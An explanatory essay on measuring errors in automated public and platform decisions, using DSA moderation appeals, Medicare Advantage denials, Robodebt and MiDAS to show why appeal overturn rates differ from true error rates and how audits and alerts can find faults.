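Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA appeals* combined the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they had reversed about four in ten. Platforms define complaints differently from one another and a few companies dominate the total, so the higher figure may not reflect a real change.

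Automated decisions are easier to identify on online platforms than in Medicare. Platforms must send the European Commission a record of each moderation decision, and its database shows whether the decision was fully automated. In early September 2026 the Commission counted 3.8 billion records from the previous 180 days, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. The remaining 57% may include decisions that software largely made and a person confirmed.

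Platforms published the first DSA transparency reports in a common format in early 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) presents the format as a way to compare companies. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes a template that covers appeals in one section and automated tools in another. Readers can therefore learn how many decisions a platform automated and how many it reversed, but not how many automated decisions it reversed.

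The outside bodies that users can turn to next also publish results, which need even more care. The largest published set comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026 and platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The centre made 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Centre examined the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
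| Centre examined the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Platform sent no content, so the user won by default | 7,378 |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it examined. The overturn rate rises to 88% if default wins are included, but a default shows only that the platform did not provide the evidence. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. The centre examined fewer than 150 suspensions and reversed about a third of them, so most of the suspended users who won by default might have lost if the centre had examined the evidence.

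The 59% also combines two kinds of complaint. The centre disagreed with 52% of decisions to remove content and 63% of decisions to leave up reported content. In the second type of case, the platform's mistake was to do too little. Even a successful complaint may change nothing, because the centre's decisions are not binding. Platforms also do not consistently say whether they have carried them out.

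### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose an agency's software refuses 1,000,000 claims. Claimants appeal 10% of the refusals, and reviewers overturn 80% of the appealed refusals. The software's error rate across all refusals could differ from 80%, because the people who appealed are not typical. Someone with payslips that contradict the decision has more reason to appeal than someone who knows she earns too much to qualify.

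If, for simplicity, we treat every overturned refusal as wrong and every upheld one as right, the agency knows about 80,000 wrong refusals and 20,000 right ones, but nothing about the other 900,000. The appeal results alone are therefore consistent with any error rate from 8% (80,000 of the million refusals), if all of those 900,000 were right, to 98% (980,000), if all were wrong.

The same calculation for Medicare Advantage in 2024 gives a range of 9% to 98%. The nH Predict complaint alleged that the tool had a 90% error rate, on the grounds that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but it also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Even if both figures are correct, the true error rate could be anything from 0.2% to almost 100%.

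A system with a low error rate can also have a high overturn rate. Social Media Today reports TikTok's claim that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct. That can be true even though platforms reverse four in ten appealed decisions, because users may appeal wrongful removals much more often than correct ones. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 24,000 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly treated users appeal and only 2% of the others do, the platform receives 31,520 appeals, of which 12,000 (38%) are justified. TikTok's figure could still be too high, since the company checked its own decisions.

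To narrow the range, the agency has to examine refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose it picks 400 of the 900,000 at random, and experienced caseworkers find that 48 (12%) were wrong. The estimate for the whole million is:

- 80,000 wrong refusals found through appeals
- 12% of 900,000, or 108,000, among the rest
- 188,000 in total, or 18.8%.

A different random sample would have given a slightly different result. The 95% margin of error on the 12% is about 3.2 percentage points either way, so the overall error rate is probably between 16% and 22%. Checking 400 files narrowed the range from 90 percentage points to about six. The agency would need to check 1,600 files in total to halve the margin of error.

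The margin of error covers only random variation in which files were sampled. If the caseworkers misjudge files, the estimate will be off by an unknown amount. The estimate also depends on whether every overturned refusal counts as an error. If a quarter of the successful appellants won because they sent new evidence, and the software had decided correctly on the evidence it had, then only 60,000 of the appealed refusals were errors and the overall error rate falls to 16.8%. The agency can settle this by recording the reason for each reversal.

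*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) audited a random sample of the prior authorisation refusals that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts checked 247 eligible cases against Medicare's coverage rules, and doctors reviewed those that depended on medical need. An estimated 13.3% of the refused requests met the rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). In 2019, insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that patients appealed.

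The audit also found that only 2.8% of the refused requests met the rules and had their refusals reversed within three months, so appeals and the insurers' own checks had corrected about a fifth of the wrong refusals in that time. Not all of the wrong refusals count as misconduct, because the inspectors could not tell whether federal guidance allowed some of the insurers' stricter criteria. The sample is also old and does not separate automated decisions from human ones, but it is much better evidence of the error rate than a count of successful appeals.

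### From one successful appeal to an investigation

Although appeals are poor at measuring how often a system fails, they can be very good at revealing why. An agency can handle successful appeals as IT staff handle repeated incidents, by looking for a common cause:

1. The reviewer records the cause of the wrong decision, such as misread data, an outdated record, a wrong rule or poor judgment. New evidence that the agency could not have had is a separate category.
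2. Someone outside the appeals team asks whether the same cause could have affected other people.
3. If it could, the agency opens a problem record and gives it to an official who has the power to suspend the software or the rule.
4. Staff search past decisions for the same pattern and check a sample by hand.
5. The official either corrects all the affected decisions or explains in writing why the fault was confined to one case.

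The Medicare audit includes a case in which a provider's challenge exposed a system error. An insurer refused to pay $668 for a cancer patient's radiation therapy because it had no record of approving treatment on that date. The provider disputed the refusal and sent a screenshot of the approval. The insurer found that its system had misread the dates the approval covered. It reversed the refusal and reported that it had corrected the system.

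Another insurer refused a $108 claim for physical therapy because its software had matched the provider to the wrong tax number. The insurer noticed the error only when the inspectors happened to include the claim in their sample. The same fault may have affected 163 other claims. Few people would appeal over $108, so an agency that relies on appeals alone will tend to miss faults that cost each person little.

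Some faults become visible only when the number of successful appeals rises. Suppose reviewers at the benefits agency usually overturn 20 refusals a week. If the cases are independent, the weekly count will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.5, the square root of the average. Three standard deviations above 20 is 33.4, so an alert set at that level fires at 34 overturns in a week.

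Chance alone would produce a weekly count of 34 or more about once in seven years. If a fault doubled the average to 40, the alert would have about an 85% chance of firing in the first affected week. If a smaller fault raised the average only to 30, the chance would be about one in four each week, so the fault would probably take several weeks to show. The agency needs to adjust the threshold when it handles more claims or clears a backlog of appeals, since either would raise the count without any new fault.

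Counting overturns by cause makes the alert more sensitive. If 20 overturns a week include only one for misread income, a rise to six would hardly affect the total but would be obvious in its own category. With counts this small, though, the same formula sets the threshold at 4, which chance alone reaches about once a year for any one cause. An agency that tracks 20 causes would get a false alarm every two or three weeks, and might prefer a threshold of 5.

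Like the population stability index, this alert cannot detect a fault that has existed since the software's first day, so the agency needs the random audit for that. It also needs a rule for appeals decided on a point of law. If a tribunal decides that the agency's method of calculating income is unlawful, the ruling affects everyone whose income the agency calculated that way, and the agency has no reason to wait for 33 more.

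### Delay, and people who seldom appeal

Overturns are also a late signal. If a fault causes 30 more wrongful refusals a day, 10% of those people appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, there will be about 17 more overturns a week, usually enough to set off the alert. But if claimants take three weeks to appeal and reviewers take six weeks to decide, the first overturn arrives after nine weeks, when about 1,890 people have been wrongly refused. Counting appeals as they arrive, sorted by the reason the claimant gives, would remove most of the six-week delay.

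Even a quick appeal is too slow for some people. Patients who appealed a refusal of nursing facility care waited six days on average, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to AHCA/NCAL's *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates for Medicare Advantage*. AHCA/NCAL represents nursing facilities, which lose money when insurers refuse care, but these figures come from the inspector general. A patient who waits in hospital may have to pay a daily charge, and one who goes home may drop the appeal, which leaves the refusal on record as unchallenged.

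People who rarely appeal can disappear from the figures. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 2,000 people in each of two districts. In the first, an advice centre helps people appeal, and 30% of them do. In the second, which has no centre, 5% do. If reviewers reverse 90% of the refusals that are appealed, the agency records 540 overturns in the first district and 90 in the second. A manager who used overturns to decide where to look for faults would send staff to the first district, although the software wrongly refused the same number of people in both.

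Nursing home residents may be in the same position as the second district. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers refused 40% of their requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% for everyone else. The difference may be partly justified, because these patients already receive some care where they live. But many are frail or have dementia, so a lack of appeals wouldn't be good evidence that they accept the decisions. An agency can allow for this by drawing a separate audit sample from each group it thinks may appeal less.

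### Robodebt

The Australian government kept using an unlawful method of calculating welfare debts for more than two years after a tribunal first ruled against it. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, began in 2015 and used no machine learning. Software compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly earnings that people had declared to the welfare agency Centrelink. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why, often with payslips several years old. If the person gave no explanation, the software divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

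This method gives wrong answers for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully declares no earnings in those 13 fortnights. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, so the software treats her as having concealed that amount in each fortnight she claimed benefits. An average is not evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight, which is what the law based entitlement on.

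People could ask Centrelink to review a debt and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, ruled that the department could not base a debt on averaged income. It had to prove what the person had earned, and could use its legal powers to get the records from employers. Carney made four more such rulings that year, and other members also set aside such debts.

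The rulings did not stop the scheme, because each one bound the department only in the appellant's case. The tribunal's first-level decisions were also private, so other recipients and their lawyers could not rely on them. The department did not appeal to the second level, where a decision would have been public and harder to ignore. It dealt with each successful appellant and kept using the same method for everyone else. Most recipients never appealed, and many paid debts they did not owe.

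Public legal action took longer. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019, but the government withdrew the debt, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized, brought a second case. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone, and conceded in court that Amato's debt was invalid. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

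The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. It also found that the proposal put to ministers did not disclose this warning. Officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman about the legal advice during a 2017 investigation. An outside law firm advised in 2018 that the method was unlawful, and the department left the advice in draft. The commission also heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

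The Commission also examined why the tribunal's rulings had so little effect. It recommended that the agency set up a system to identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and alert senior lawyers to them, and that the tribunal publish such decisions. Both would have helped, but the evidence about the 2014 and 2018 advice suggests that some officials already knew of the legal problem. Publication is probably the more important remedy, because officials who prefer not to act on a ruling can ignore it even when an internal system brings it to their attention.

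### MiDAS

In Michigan, a mass review of past decisions eventually produced a count of errors across nearly all the cases, which appeal figures cannot provide. The state's unemployment insurance agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The program compared claimants' records with employers' and looked for signs of fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a period when their actual earnings had varied.

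When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using when the benefits ended. If no reply came within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without a human decision. The claimant then owed the benefits, interest, and a penalty of up to four times the value of the benefits. Many people learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the 30-day deadline for an appeal had passed. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that such a system is accurate.

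The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after claimants and a trade union had sued. It then re-examined the earlier ones. An initial review of 22,427 automated findings concluded that 93% were wrong. Robert Charette, writing in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, gave figures for the completed review:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
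| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

"Wrong" here means that the fraud finding was not upheld. Some of these claimants had still been overpaid because of an honest mistake. The agency was also judging its own decisions, although it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its errors. The lower error rate for cases with human involvement does not prove that people corrected the software, because the two groups may have included different kinds of cases. A person had taken part in almost 10,000 of the findings that were not upheld.

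The state completed the review in 2017 and refunded about $21 million. By then, some claimants had waited nearly four years. In 2022 Michigan's highest court allowed claimants to seek damages from the agency for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

In both cases, people could win their appeals while the system kept making the same error. Each successful appeal corrected one person's outcome, and the agency could then treat the matter as closed. The opposite also happened in Michigan. After the agency stopped the automated findings in 2015, new claimants were safer, but thousands of earlier ones still had fraud on their records.

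A benefits agency can guard against both failures by keeping a successful appeal open until someone has established whether the cause of the error is still operating and who else it has affected. When a ruling finds a method unlawful, the agency could set itself a deadline, perhaps 30 days, to either appeal publicly or stop using the method. Under such a rule, the Australian government would have had to make that choice in April 2017.
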